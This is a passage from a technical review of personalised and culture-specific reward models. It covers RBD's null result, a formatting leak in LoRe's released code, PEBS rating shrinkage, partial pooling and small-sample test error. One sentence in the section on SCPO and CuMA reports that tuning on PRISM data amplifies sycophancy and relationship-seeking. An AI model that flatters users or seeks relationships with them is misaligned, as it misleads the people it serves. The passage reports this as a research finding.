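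The population term $\bar w$ is the same for everyone, so $V\bar w$ is one scoring direction for the whole population. The deviation $\delta_u$ is specific to user $u$. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero after training gives a shared model to use as the control, without a second training run. A shared model trained alone could differ slightly, because here the shared direction is learned together with the personal terms.

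Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss over all pairs plus two penalties,

$$\lambda_{\text{pop}}\lVert V\bar w\rVert^2+\lambda_\delta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\lVert V\delta_u\rVert^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of users. With separate strengths, a developer can hold back the personal terms without weakening the shared direction. Eldagla and colleagues chose both strengths on validation data.

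The features came from Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a frozen reward model with 8 billion parameters. The team used 1,029 users and 15,754 held-out pairs from PRISM, with a median of 15 held-out pairs per user. It kept English data from Community Alignment users with at least 50 pairs and sampled 200 of those users, who had a median of 225 pairs each. It split the Community Alignment data by conversation turn, so that pairs from one turn never fell on both sides of the split.

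On Community Alignment, the unmodified reward model had an accuracy of 0.640, and RBD's was about 0.030 higher. Removing the personal terms from RBD changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, pooled over runs with 1 to 20 scoring directions and five random seeds, so the whole improvement came from the shared direction. In the swap test on both datasets, a direction fitted to another, randomly chosen user predicted a user's choices about as well as the user's own direction.

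The team tried nine penalty strengths, including zero, in case an overly strong penalty on the deviations had suppressed real differences. The personal terms never helped by more than the noise between runs. The team also found no gain when it restricted the test to the 141 users with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250.

Results were no better for new users. The team fitted the model on 140 users, froze $V$ and $\bar w$, and learned only a new $\delta_u$ for each of the other 60.

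| Pairs from each new user | Base reward model | Shared direction only | After personal adaptation | Change from adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6376 | 0.6664 | 0.6540 | −0.0124 ± 0.0129 |
| 10 | 0.6376 | 0.6664 | 0.6550 | −0.0114 ± 0.0097 |
| 25 | 0.6376 | 0.6664 | 0.6630 | −0.0034 ± 0.0036 |
| 50 | 0.6376 | 0.6664 | 0.6611 | −0.0053 ± 0.0034 |

The losses are about as large as the variation between runs, so the table doesn't establish that adaptation hurts. But adaptation never helped, and the shared direction beat the base model by 0.029 on people whose labels weren't used to train it.

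### What the shared direction learned

The shared direction may capture preferences common to all people, or only patterns specific to one study's annotators and answers. Evidence from the same paper favours the second explanation. In a separate run on a single split, the direction fitted to Community Alignment reached an accuracy of 0.705 on that dataset's held-out pairs, compared with 0.636 for the original reward head. The direction fitted to PRISM reached 0.598 on the same pairs, below the original head.

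The team compared the direction with 11 concept directions to find out what it rewards. Each concept direction was built from texts that a language model wrote to differ in one quality. The direction matched seven concepts, including confidence, helpfulness and fluency, better than random directions did, but the cosine similarities were all below 0.08. The concept directions also depended on which model wrote the texts, and for repetition, two models produced directions pointing opposite ways. The concept matches are therefore weak evidence about what annotators liked.

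As a swap test between groups that differ only by chance, the team split 941 Community Alignment users into two random halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.37 but were almost interchangeable as predictors. On one half's held-out pairs, the direction fitted to the other half had an accuracy of 0.670, compared with 0.672 for the half's own direction. Heads fitted to two countries could likewise have very different weights and still rank nearly every pair the same way.

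### Could the method have found real differences?

A finding of no effect is informative only if the method can detect real effects, so Eldagla and colleagues tested this by planting preferences in two datasets.

In the simulated population of 60 personas described earlier, one global direction and the base reward model predicted preferences with accuracy close to chance (0.52 and 0.48). A persona's own fitted direction reached 0.91 on the same split, while another persona's direction reached about 0.58. Averaged over four seeds, the persona's own direction led by 0.40. However, the direction RBD fitted was closest to the persona's own planted direction for only about half of the personas. RBD could therefore predict a persona's choices well without reliably telling similar personas apart.

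The other control used PRISM's real answers, with about 15 pairs per user. The team picked one direction in the feature space, removed any real preference along it, and added an artificial preference with opposite signs for two groups of users. The artificial preference was half as long as a typical difference vector between two answers. Accuracy rose from 0.54 without the artificial preference to 0.83 with it. Directions fitted to single users reached 0.88, and one global direction reached 0.57. So about 15 pairs per user are enough to recover a preference of that kind.

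That preference was very strong, however. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction carries about 1/64 of a vector's length, so an added component of one half is about 32 times larger than usual. This is a rough guide, because real feature differences don't spread evenly over the dimensions. Making the preference eight times stronger still left accuracy at 0.83, which suggests that the weaker setting was already far above what the method needs. The control therefore rules out large, simple differences between users, but the smallest difference RBD could detect is unknown, because the team reported no strengths between zero and one half.

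### The formatting fault in LoRe's code

This result conflicts with what Bose and colleagues reported for LoRe. On PRISM, they reported an accuracy of 71.0% for LoRe, compared with 62.5% for a shared model on the same frozen features. LoRe's accuracy was 71.0% even for new users, with fewer than four examples per user on average.

Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code and found an error in how it prepared the data. The code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the reward model wrapped in square brackets and quotation marks. A single scoring direction that penalised this punctuation could pick the preferred answer almost every time without using its content. The held-out pairs had the same flaw, so testing on them didn't reveal the error.

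Once both answers had the same format, accuracy fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, the level of the base reward model on PRISM. The team also discarded 151 of the 12,999 turns because they had no rejected answer and the code had scored the empty list as text.

LoRe's released code also mistakenly loaded the network without its original reward head, which the optional penalty relies on. In its place, the code used one column of the last linear layer it found, an interior layer, as the reward direction. Comparisons with the "reference model" baseline therefore used an arbitrary vector.

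After both corrections, LoRe scored 0.032 below the base model on Community Alignment. It ranked 99.5% of its training pairs correctly but only 61% of the held-out ones, compared with 72.5% and 67% for RBD. Eldagla and colleagues said that LoRe's most favourable setting was to run it without its penalty. That is doubtful, because a strong enough pull towards the correct head would have restored the base model's rankings, which were 3 points better. But this affects only the comparison between the two methods, not the finding that personal terms add nothing in RBD.

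How the formatting fault produced the published numbers is less clear. A leak this obvious should have raised the shared model's accuracy to about 98% too, but Bose and colleagues reported 62.5%. Eldagla and colleagues cite private correspondence in which Bose and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the preprocessing. LoRe was a poster at an ICML 2025 workshop, and no public correction seems to have followed.

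### Other tests on PRISM

Two other teams have run LoRe on PRISM alongside their own new methods. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) also used frozen features from a Skywork reward model. Their method mixes two shared scoring functions and trains the starting weights so that one small update on a new user's pairs improves predictions as much as possible. It also gives extra weight in training to users whose choices are hard to predict. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an entire 0.6-billion-parameter network. They represent each user as a probability distribution over tastes instead of a single point, so that predictions based on few or inconsistent labels are less confident.

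| PRISM pairwise accuracy (%) | One shared model | LoRe | PAL | The team's new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 62.5 | 71.0 | 64.9 | LoRe |
| Cai and colleagues | 64.4 | 63.0 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
| Lee and colleagues | 60.1 | 60.0 | 60.8 | 61.8 |
| Eldagla and colleagues | 63.3 | about 59 | – | no reliable gain over shared |

The rows use different splits and backbones, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Outside the original paper, LoRe never beats a shared model. The two 2026 teams don't say whether they used LoRe's released code, but their accuracies are all between 60% and 65%, so their data probably doesn't have the formatting leak.

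Both teams' own methods beat the shared model, by 0.5 and 1.7 points. Cai and colleagues' 0.5-point lead was measured with both models using the same features. They mark a larger lead as statistically significant, but that version uses features from a newer reward model. Their ablations don't include a version that keeps the shared starting weights but skips the personal update, which would show how much the personal part contributes.

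Lee and colleagues' lead may come less from capturing personal tastes than from their loss, which makes uncertain predictions less extreme. When they replaced it with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the shared model's. The shared model was badly overconfident. Its average loss on held-out pairs was 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 from always predicting 50%. A shared model trained with a similar loss to theirs might close the gap. Neither team reported a swap test.

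Results are much better with simulated users. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark in which each artificial user's preferences are a mixture of ten existing reward models, Lee and colleagues beat the shared model by about 5 points when the users were most diverse. Bose and colleagues reported a lead of more than 7 points in the same setting. The benchmark builds in the differences between users, much as RBD's own simulation does. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates personalised reward models on PersonalLLM and two other benchmarks with constructed preferences. Such results show that a method can represent disagreement, but not how much real people disagree.

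### What the null result leaves open

The unit in RBD's test is a person, not a country. If French annotators shared a distinctive taste, each one's deviation should contain it, so a very large national difference would probably have shown up, but a small one might not. With a few hundred pairs per person, the noise in one person's estimate can be much larger than the national component. Averaging over 100 people reduces independent noise by a factor of ten, so a model that pools everyone in a country could find a difference that no individual fit reveals.

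The English filter weakens even this indirect evidence. It removes about two thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment, and the remaining annotators are probably mostly American and Indian, so the 200 sampled users are unlikely to include many from France, Italy or Brazil. PRISM covers far more countries, but everyone wrote in English and the team had few pairs per person. Its participants also wrote their own prompts, which makes it hard to separate differences in what they liked from differences in what they asked about.

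The frozen features are another limit. If they barely represent a preference, only an adapter could recover it. Neither of RBD's controls tests for this, because the planted preferences lie in the same features. Eldagla and colleagues also point out that all of the real-data results rest on a single reward model's features. They limit their conclusion to what their setup can recover and don't claim that individual preferences are absent.

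A study of how people use a rating scale offers a little evidence on geography. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fitted a personal slope and offset for each of 1,394 PRISM participants, to convert a shared reward model's score into that person's rating from 0 to 100. This reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.58%. Pairwise accuracy stayed at 68.34%, because a positive slope preserves the order of the scores. A personal or national part can therefore improve predicted ratings without predicting any more choices correctly.

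Raj then tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency explained the fitted slopes and offsets. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and the offset remained significant, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. Region didn't explain how generous or spread out people's ratings were, but people in two regions can use the scale identically and still prefer different answers.

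### SCPO and CuMA under the same test

The positive results for SCPO and CuMA come from experiments that each lack at least one of the two comparisons.

SCPO's evidence lacks both, so its gain could come from learning how PRISM participants in general rate answers. RBD's results make that explanation more plausible. Its shared direction used no information about countries, yet it improved results on PRISM from 59.0% to 63.3% in one run, about as much as SCPO's country models gained on their smaller backbone. The backbones and splits differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but national differences aren't needed to explain a gain of this size.

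Oh and colleagues' control with random subsets of pairs supports their filter, but it doesn't show whether nationality matters, because the filter could equally be selecting pairs that are informative about PRISM participants in all countries.

*PRISM-X* (2026) reports that people consistently preferred language models fine-tuned on PRISM data in blind evaluations, and that this tuning amplifies traits like sycophancy and relationship-seeking. Most raters may well share a liking for flattery, so their preference for the tuned models doesn't prove that the models fit them personally or culturally.

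CuMA gives stronger evidence of an advantage over a shared model, since it beat both a single shared adapter and full fine-tuning. Those baselines probably also had the person's profile in the prompt, so the comparison is between two ways of using the profile.

CuMA doesn't report a swap test, in which the trained model receives another country's profile with everything else unchanged. The router uses the profile, but the profile also lists age, education and employment. Changing only the country would isolate the effect of culture.

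### A country-level experiment

Existing data would allow a decisive test. A research team could set aside a fifth of Community Alignment's annotators in each country, about 720 people and 48,000 comparisons in total, and use them only for testing. Holding out whole people is essential because, if the same annotators appeared in training and testing, the France-specific part could score well by learning the habits of 505 particular French people.

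Language complicates the swap test. Most labels from France are on French text, which Brazil's part has hardly seen in training, so it could fail on French pairs because the language is unfamiliar. The shared model could also infer the country from the language and adjust its scores without any national part. One remedy is to have annotators in all five countries judge the same answers in translation, and to always give the reward model the English version. Then only the annotators differ between countries. English loses distinctions such as the one between *aap* and *tum*, so the team should repeat the experiment with the original languages.

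The survey by Zhang and colleagues came close to this arrangement. Its 60 prompts are too few to train on, but its individual responses would make an excellent test set for culture-specific parts trained on Community Alignment.

The team would fit four models to the same training labels:

- a shared reward head, carefully regularised;
- the same head plus a deviation for each country, in the manner of RBD;
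- the same head plus deviations for made-up groups of shuffled annotators, the control suggested earlier for separate heads;
- a model with a low-rank adapter and a head for each country, in case the frozen features are the obstacle.

Each country's part would then score every country's held-out pairs, giving a five-by-five table of accuracies for each kind of national part. Resampling whole annotators would give realistic error bars, because one person's choices resemble each other. If the shared and national models ranked 10% of the pairs differently, the error on the average gain would be about 0.15 points with independent choices and perhaps twice that in practice, so the test could detect an average gain of one point. For France alone, with about 100 held-out people, the error would be over twice as large, and the test could miss a one-point gain.

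Average accuracy can also hide the cases that matter most, as in the pooling example at the start. The team should therefore report accuracy by country, and separately for pairs on which the countries' majorities differ. It should identify those pairs using the choices of annotators in the training set, so that noise in the test labels doesn't affect which pairs are included.

Before interpreting a failure, the team would need to plant national differences of several strengths, many far weaker than the one in RBD's control, to find the smallest one the experiment can detect.

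If the national deviations beat the shared head, the made-up groups and the other countries' parts, the countries differ in ways that a separate head can use. If the made-up groups do equally well, the extra parameters are helping for reasons unrelated to culture. If the national parts win the swap test but lose to the shared head, that would suggest the differences are real but there are too few labels to estimate them. If only the adapters succeed, the differences are real, but the frozen features didn't contain them.

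## What can be learned for a group with few labels?

A shared model can predict a country's choices better than the part trained for that country, even when the country differs from the others, because a few labels may not reveal how it differs. Suppose that across all countries, people prefer a formal answer to a casual one by an average score gap of 0.5, and that people in one country prefer it by 0.8. If the developer has only 50 choices from that country, an estimate from those alone is right on average, but its standard error is about 0.28, so it could easily come out at 0.5 or 1.1. The pooled estimate rests on thousands of labels and is always close to 0.5, which is about 0.3 too low for this country. The two errors are about the same size, and a compromise between the estimates does better than either.

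### How much weight a group's own labels should get

Statisticians call this compromise partial pooling. Let $\theta$ be the group's true score gap, $\mu$ the average over all groups and $x$ the estimate from the group's own labels. The partially pooled estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\omega x+(1-\omega)\mu,$$

where the weight $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1. Its error has two parts. The noise in the group's labels adds $\omega(x-\theta)$, and the pull towards the average adds $(1-\omega)(\mu-\theta)$. Write $V$ for the sampling variance of $x$ and $\tau^2$ for the variance of the true gaps between groups. The two parts are independent, so the average squared error is

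$$\omega^2V+(1-\omega)^2\tau^2.$$

Its slope with respect to $\omega$ is $2\omega V-2(1-\omega)\tau^2$, which is zero at

$$\omega=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V}.$$

When $n$ people choose between two answers and split almost evenly, the estimated score gap has a variance of about $4/n$. If the true gap varies between groups with a standard deviation of 0.2 ($\tau^2=0.04$), a typical group would prefer one answer 55% of the time on a pair that divides people evenly overall.

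| Labels from the group | Weight $\omega$ | Typical error, group's labels only | Typical error, average only | Typical error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

With fewer than 100 labels, the average of all groups predicts a typical group better than its own labels do. Ten labels add almost nothing because the groups differ so little. If the standard deviation between groups were 0.5, ten labels would get a weight of 0.38.

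The partial pooling formula minimises the average error over all groups, so it can increase the error for an unusual group. Suppose a group has 50 labels and its true gap is 0.6 above the average, three times the typical deviation. Its typical error is 0.41 under partial pooling, against 0.28 with its own labels alone. Small groups with unusual preferences therefore lose the most, and developers have the strongest reason to build culture-specific parts for these groups.

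A developer also has to estimate $\tau^2$. The usual estimate is the variance of the groups' own estimates minus the average sampling variance, or zero if the result is negative. This works well with a thousand people, but with five countries it is little more than a guess, because the variance of five numbers has a standard error of about 70% of its own size. Trying several values and comparing them on held-out pairs is safer.

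For a country with no labels, $V$ is infinite and $\omega$ is zero, so the formula returns the average. A demographic profile might improve on that, but CuMA's test held out combinations of traits, not whole countries.

### The same compromise as a penalty

A reward head has thousands of weights, and developers rarely compute $\omega$ for each one. They get the same effect by adding a penalty to the training loss. Near its lowest point, the group's summed loss is approximately $(\theta-x)^2/2V$ plus a constant. Adding a penalty on the squared distance from the average gives

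$$\frac{(\theta-x)^2}{2V}+\frac{(\theta-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2},$$

and the value of $\theta$ that minimises this sum is exactly the weighted average above. For a whole head, the penalty is $\lambda\lVert v_c-\bar v\rVert^2$, where $v_c$ is the country's head, $\bar v$ is the shared one and $\lambda=1/(2\tau^2)$. A large $\lambda$ amounts to assuming that countries hardly differ.

As a country supplies more labels, its summed loss grows while the penalty stays the same, so its head can move further from the shared one. If the developer instead divides each country's loss by its number of labels, as LoRe's training objective does for each user, the penalty restricts a head trained on 30,000 labels as strongly as one trained on 30.

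Reward Basis Decomposition adds up the loss over all pairs and penalises each user's deviation in this way. For Community Alignment and PRISM, Eldagla and colleagues tried penalty strengths from 0.001 to 10 and used validation to select 10 for the personal deviations and 0.01 for the shared direction. The strong penalty on personal deviations corresponds to a small $\tau^2$ in the formula, but this result is weak evidence by itself because accuracy hardly differed between settings. Even with that penalty, five pairs from a new user lowered accuracy by about a point, which is within the variation between runs.

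A single penalty strength also assumes that countries differ equally in all 4,096 directions. A reward basis goes further and assumes that they do not differ at all outside the few shared directions, where $\tau^2$ is zero.

An adapter of zero leaves the backbone unchanged, so an adapter's distance from the shared model is the size of its correction $BA$. The developer can penalise $\lVert BA\rVert^2$ or, more simply, the sizes of $A$ and $B$ separately. If all countries share a common adapter, the penalty should apply to each country's distance from that adapter.

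Starting from shared weights and stopping early has a similar effect, because a few small training steps can't move the weights far. Cai and colleagues' method takes only one step per user. On PRISM, its accuracy for people outside its training set was 64.9%, compared with 64.2% for one shared model. Accuracy fell to 63.1% when the team dropped the learned starting point and fitted each person's weights independently. The differences from the shared model (0.7 points above and 1.1 below) are not much larger than the variation between random splits (0.4 to 0.8 points), but the three results are in the order expected from partial pooling.

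### PEBS: one line per rater

Raj applied the formula directly to the way people use a rating scale. The method, per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage (PEBS), starts from one shared reward model, in this case a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a low-rank adapter trained on PRISM pairs. It then fits a straight line for each participant $j$,

$$\text{rating}=\alpha_j\,r(x,y)+\beta_j,$$

where the slope $\alpha_j$ is the number of rating points that the participant adds per unit of reward, and the offset $\beta_j$ is the participant's baseline. Ordinary least squares gives a first estimate of both. PEBS then shrinks each towards the average over all participants, with its own $\omega$. The reward model itself needs no further training.

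The offsets of PRISM participants have a standard deviation of about 10.8 points on the 100-point scale, so $\tau^2$ is 115.7. Individual ratings scatter by about 23.5 points around the line, so an offset estimated from $n$ ratings has a variance of roughly $552/n$. The weight is 0.51 at five ratings and 0.91 at 50. If someone's first five ratings average 20 points above what the shared model predicts, PEBS sets their offset about 10 points above the average.

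| Conversion from reward to rating | Typical error (points) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | baseline |
| A line per participant, no shrinkage | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| A line per participant, shrunk (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.58% |

These figures come from five-fold cross-validation on 1,394 participants. Most of the gain comes from fitting each participant separately. Shrinkage adds little on average because participants gave about 49 ratings each, which leaves $\omega$ close to one for most offsets. It matters much more for people with few ratings. In a test with smaller samples, individual lines without shrinkage needed 20 ratings per person to match the single line, while PEBS beat the single line from five ratings.

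Shrinking the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for the slopes alone. Shrinking the offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information. So PEBS mostly learns how generously each person rates rather than which answers they like.

That is also why pairwise accuracy can't change. If $\alpha_j$ is positive, $\alpha_j r_A+\beta_j$ is greater than $\alpha_j r_B+\beta_j$ exactly when $r_A$ is greater than $r_B$, so each participant's answers stay in the same order and best-of-N selection picks the same one. Raj proves this for positive slopes and then checks the fitted slopes. One of the 1,394 participants had a slightly negative slope, but accuracy was the same with and without PEBS. A slope and offset for a whole country would have the same limit, so they couldn't repair the pooling example, in which the smaller group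 wants the opposite ranking.

The Bradley–Terry loss can improve without any change in accuracy, because it depends on the size of the gaps between scores. It fell by 5.7%, and most of the gain came from a minority of participants. The slopes are a more likely cause than Raj's explanation, which is that these people have unusual offsets on hard pairs, because an offset cancels when one person's two scores are subtracted.

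### Do group labels replace individual fitting?

Group labels explained very little in Raj's test of six participant features. Region had no reliable effect on slopes or offsets, and gender had only a small effect on offsets. In the formula, this means the variance between regions is much smaller than the variance between people in the same region, so shrinking a Mexican participant's line towards a Latin American average instead of the overall average would change very little.

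The result applies only to how people use the scale. For preferences between answers, a developer could pool in two steps, shrinking each country's head towards the shared head and each person's weights towards their country's. If countries barely differ, the estimated variance between them will be near zero, so the country step will have almost no effect and won't reduce accuracy.

### PEBS in policy training, and where it failed

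Raj also tested whether better-scaled rewards help to train a policy, using PPO on PRISM with a Skywork reward model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The policy trained on the uncorrected reward collapsed at a KL divergence of 1.0 or more from its starting point. The policy trained on the shrunk reward did not collapse, and it scored 2.16 higher on the judge's scale. The test covered only one policy model and one reward model. A slope also changes how strongly the reward is weighted relative to the penalty that keeps the policy near its start, so a well-chosen single scale for everyone might have prevented the collapse too.

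Raj also relabelled preference pairs with the corrected reward and trained new policies on them with direct preference optimisation. Accuracy on pairs from held-out people rose by 12.9 points for a Mistral model, averaged over seven runs, and by 8.8 points for a Llama model in a single run. The source of this gain is unclear, because the corrected and uncorrected rewards give the same winner whenever both answers in a pair use the same person's line. Relabelling with the uncorrected reward might therefore have worked as well.

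PEBS failed or fell behind in several places:

- With about three ratings per person, its error was higher than that of the single line. With the correct variances, the formula can't do worse on average than the shared estimate, so the estimated variances or the straight-line model must be off. Raj recommends using the single line until a person has given five ratings.
- Its predictions were worse than the single line's for 28.1% of participants. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters where extreme views matter.
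- On MultiPref, a dataset of five-point preferences instead of continuous ratings, Raj's forecasting formula predicted a gain of 18%, and the actual gain was 0.5%. The ratings there violate the assumption of normally distributed differences between raters.
- Raj also treated five quality ratings of each answer, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they came from five raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence, the error on coherence more than doubled on two of four backbones, Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B. Those two gave nearly the same coherence score to every answer.
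- When Raj held out whole conversations, the gain on PRISM shrank to 5.88%. P-GenRM, a method that groups users around learned prototypes, reached 8.13% in the same test.

### Inferring a group's preferences from examples

Partial pooling needs an explicit variance or a penalty strength. In an older alternative, a network learns how far to move from the average. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) attaches a small transformer to a frozen language model. The language model turns each survey question and answer option into a vector, and the transformer receives that vector along with the share of a group that chose the option.

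In each training step, the developer picks one group and randomly splits its questions into examples and targets. The transformer is given the shares for the examples and has to predict them for the targets. The number of examples varies from one to nearly all the questions, so the transformer is also trained to predict from very few examples, across many groups. For a new group, the developer supplies its examples as input and changes no weights.

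Zhao and colleagues trained on some of 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries and tested on the rest. With 15 or 20 examples per group, the module matched the actual answer shares of new countries 8.4% better than the next best method. Fewer than ten examples were enough to improve its predictions for Nigeria. Methods that used only the new group's examples did worse. A separate reward model per group did worse than fine-tuning the language model per group, and they suspect overfitting was the cause. Putting the examples in the language model's prompt gave worse predictions than using no examples.

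In the group tests, each of the 15 examples is a share that summarises the answers of everyone surveyed in that group, often hundreds of people, so the examples are far less noisy than 15 individual choices. The survey questions are also the same for all groups, so the module could learn in training how the average country answers each one. A baseline that predicts this average would show how much the examples add, but the comparison doesn't include one.

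Later tests on preference pairs gave weaker results. Cai and colleagues trained the module on PRISM, treating each user as a group, and it scored 64.2%, against 64.4% for one shared model. On Reddit summaries, with up to 150 training pairs per user, it scored 68.6%, against 68.1%, a difference within the variation between splits.

*Group Preference Optimization* used multiple-choice surveys in English, and Zhao and colleagues list longer answers as future work. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a related design that works with preference pairs directly. For each example pair, its transformer reads the difference between the two answers' feature vectors and a label for the preferred answer. It then predicts which answer the same type of person would choose in a new pair.

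### How small test sets limit what anyone can measure

Few labels also make a method hard to evaluate. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, the accuracy measured on $n$ independent test pairs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With a true accuracy of 60% and 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the measured accuracy could easily be 55% or 65%.

Pairs from the same person are not independent, because a model that misjudges someone once is more likely to do so again. If each person contributes $m$ pairs, and the model's correctness on any two of them has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the measured accuracy grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 15 pairs per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.7, and the standard error rises from 3.5 points to 4.5.

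Noise of this kind can look like a real difference between users. Cai and colleagues report that their model was 37.9% accurate, well below chance, for the tenth of PRISM users it served worst. But if the model were 65% accurate for every user, and each user had 15 test pairs (the median in the PRISM split that Eldagla and colleagues used), the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 43% from noise alone.

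PRISM's small national samples make the problem severe. The table uses Kirk and colleagues' counts of participants by country of residence. It assumes a developer holds out a fifth of each country's people for testing and gets about 19 pairs from each person, as Raj did. The last column applies to two models that are tested on the same pairs and rank 10% of them differently.

| Country of residence | Participants | People held out | Test pairs | Standard error of one accuracy at 60% (points) | Standard error of the difference between two models (points) |
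|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 386 | 77 | 1,463 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| United Kingdom | 340 | 68 | 1,292 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| South Africa | 86 | 17 | 323 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Mexico | 67 | 13 | 247 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Canada | 54 | 11 | 209 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Spain | 18 | 4 | 76 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| France | 12 | 2 | 38 | 7.9 | 5.1 |

The errors are optimistic because the calculation treats all pairs as independent and ignores the 7% of participants who filled in the survey but had no conversations. New Zealand (77 participants), Australia (72), Chile (65) and Israel (61) fall between South Africa and Canada. Each of the other 29 countries has 18 participants or fewer. India and Brazil, two of the five countries in Community Alignment, have no residents in PRISM, and Italy has 13.

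Part of the cause is the recruitment site, where all 6,584 eligible workers in Africa who were fluent in English and lived in their country of birth were in South Africa. PRISM includes 19 people born in Nigeria, but none who live there. About 12% of all participants live outside their country of birth, so a developer also has to decide whether country of birth or country of residence defines the group.

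A test at the usual 5% threshold will detect a real gain four times out of five only if the gain is at least about 2.8 times its standard error. For two models that differ on 10% of pairs, that means at least 2.3 points in the US, 4.9 in South Africa and 6.1 in Canada. The gains reported on PRISM over a well-trained alternative are smaller. The two newer methods for individual users gained 0.5 to 1.7 points, and the tuned version of SCPO beat plain fine-tuning by 1.3 points.

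Averaging over countries reduces the noise, but not enough for SCPO. Its seven countries have 482 participants, and the team held out 15% of them, or about 72 people. With 19 pairs per person, and if the two models disagree on 10% of pairs, the standard error of the average lead would be about 0.85 points, so a lead of 1.3 points could easily be chance.

Partial pooling can also make the reported results for small groups more stable. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) ranks chatbots with a Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The model gives each chatbot an overall skill score plus adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics, and estimates them all together with partial pooling. Because the adjustments are additive, the model can separate the effect of age from that of politics even though every rater has both. A developer could report a reward model's accuracy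 by country in the same way. An unusually high or low accuracy among 11 Canadians would then move towards the average unless the data strongly supported it.

This makes the estimates steadier but adds no new evidence about the country. Detecting a one-point gain between two models that differ on 10% of pairs takes about 7,800 independent test pairs. At 19 pairs per person, the test set alone would need more than 400 people from one country, and even the American sample in PRISM has only 386.

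## Can a single model told the culture do the same job?

A developer who has only a few dozen annotators from a country can name the country in the model's input instead of adding a country-specific adapter and head. One network with one head then scores answers for every culture. Its score is $r(x,c,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $c$ is the culture's name or a description of the person. Sometimes the prompt implies the culture, as in a request for a picture of friends sharing feijoada in a Brazilian home. All the labels train the same weights, and the network can also use what it learned about the culture in text pretraining.

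### One head, two opposite rankings

Naming the group in the input lets the score differ between groups, so the pooling example no longer rules out a single model.

However, the culture has to change how the network judges an answer. Suppose the backbone's features were a simple sum of a part for the culture and a part for the answer:

$$h(x,c,y)=a(x,c)+b(x,y).$$

If naming the culture $c$ only shifted every answer's score by the same amount, the score gap between answers A and B would be $w^\top\big(b(x,A)-b(x,B)\big)$, which doesn't contain $c$. Naming India might raise every score by 2, but every ranking would stay the same. To rank a pair in opposite orders for two cultures, some layer has to combine the culture with a property of the answer, so that formality adds to the score for one country and subtracts from it for another. A transformer can compute such combinations, but it is unlikely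 to learn them unless its training pairs require them. Separate heads can reverse the ranking simply by using different weights for each culture.

### Adding a persona to an existing reward model

The simplest version of this design needs no training, because the developer just puts a description of the group in front of the prompt. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested this on open reward models after measuring whose opinions seven of them matched by default. Each model scored every answer option to questions from American opinion surveys, and a softmax converted the scores into percentages. Elle then compared these percentages with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

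The models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Similarity to respondents overall depended mostly on which model was used, and on PRISM it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

Elle then tried three ways of steering the models towards a group: a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question about the trait with its answer filled in. Most models matched the target group better without steering. The paper reports almost no statistically significant effects, but its overall tests found differences, with $p<0.001$ and effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15. Steering probably changes the scores slightly without reliably moving them towards the group's real opinions.

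On StereoSet, a collection of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, steering made two of five models more likely to favour the stereotyped text and one less likely. The other two barely changed.

The sum of features above suggests that the effects may be weak because a persona raises the scores of all the options by the same amount, which leaves the softmax percentages unchanged. These were also general reward models, not trained on pairs whose labels depended on a stated persona. The steering test covered American demographic groups, not countries, and most of the data date from 2024. The test is good evidence against relying on a persona prompt alone, but it doesn't cover models trained with the culture in the input.

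### CARB: how well do reward models judge cultural answers?

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that measures how well existing reward models judge answers about different cultures. It has 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, which are labeled by language, so Arabic stands for Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Jordan. The prompts cover four domains, which are everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and language (such as the meaning of idioms).

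Each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Usually, a strong language model wrote the good answer using reference material about the right culture. Other models wrote the bad answers from material on the same topic but about a different culture. For example, a question about China might come with bad answers based on American or Mexican customs.

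CARB mostly tests whether a model can recognise the answer that fits a written reference, rather than predict which answer people in the culture would choose. Students who checked samples against the source material agreed 72% of the time on whether the good answers suited the culture.

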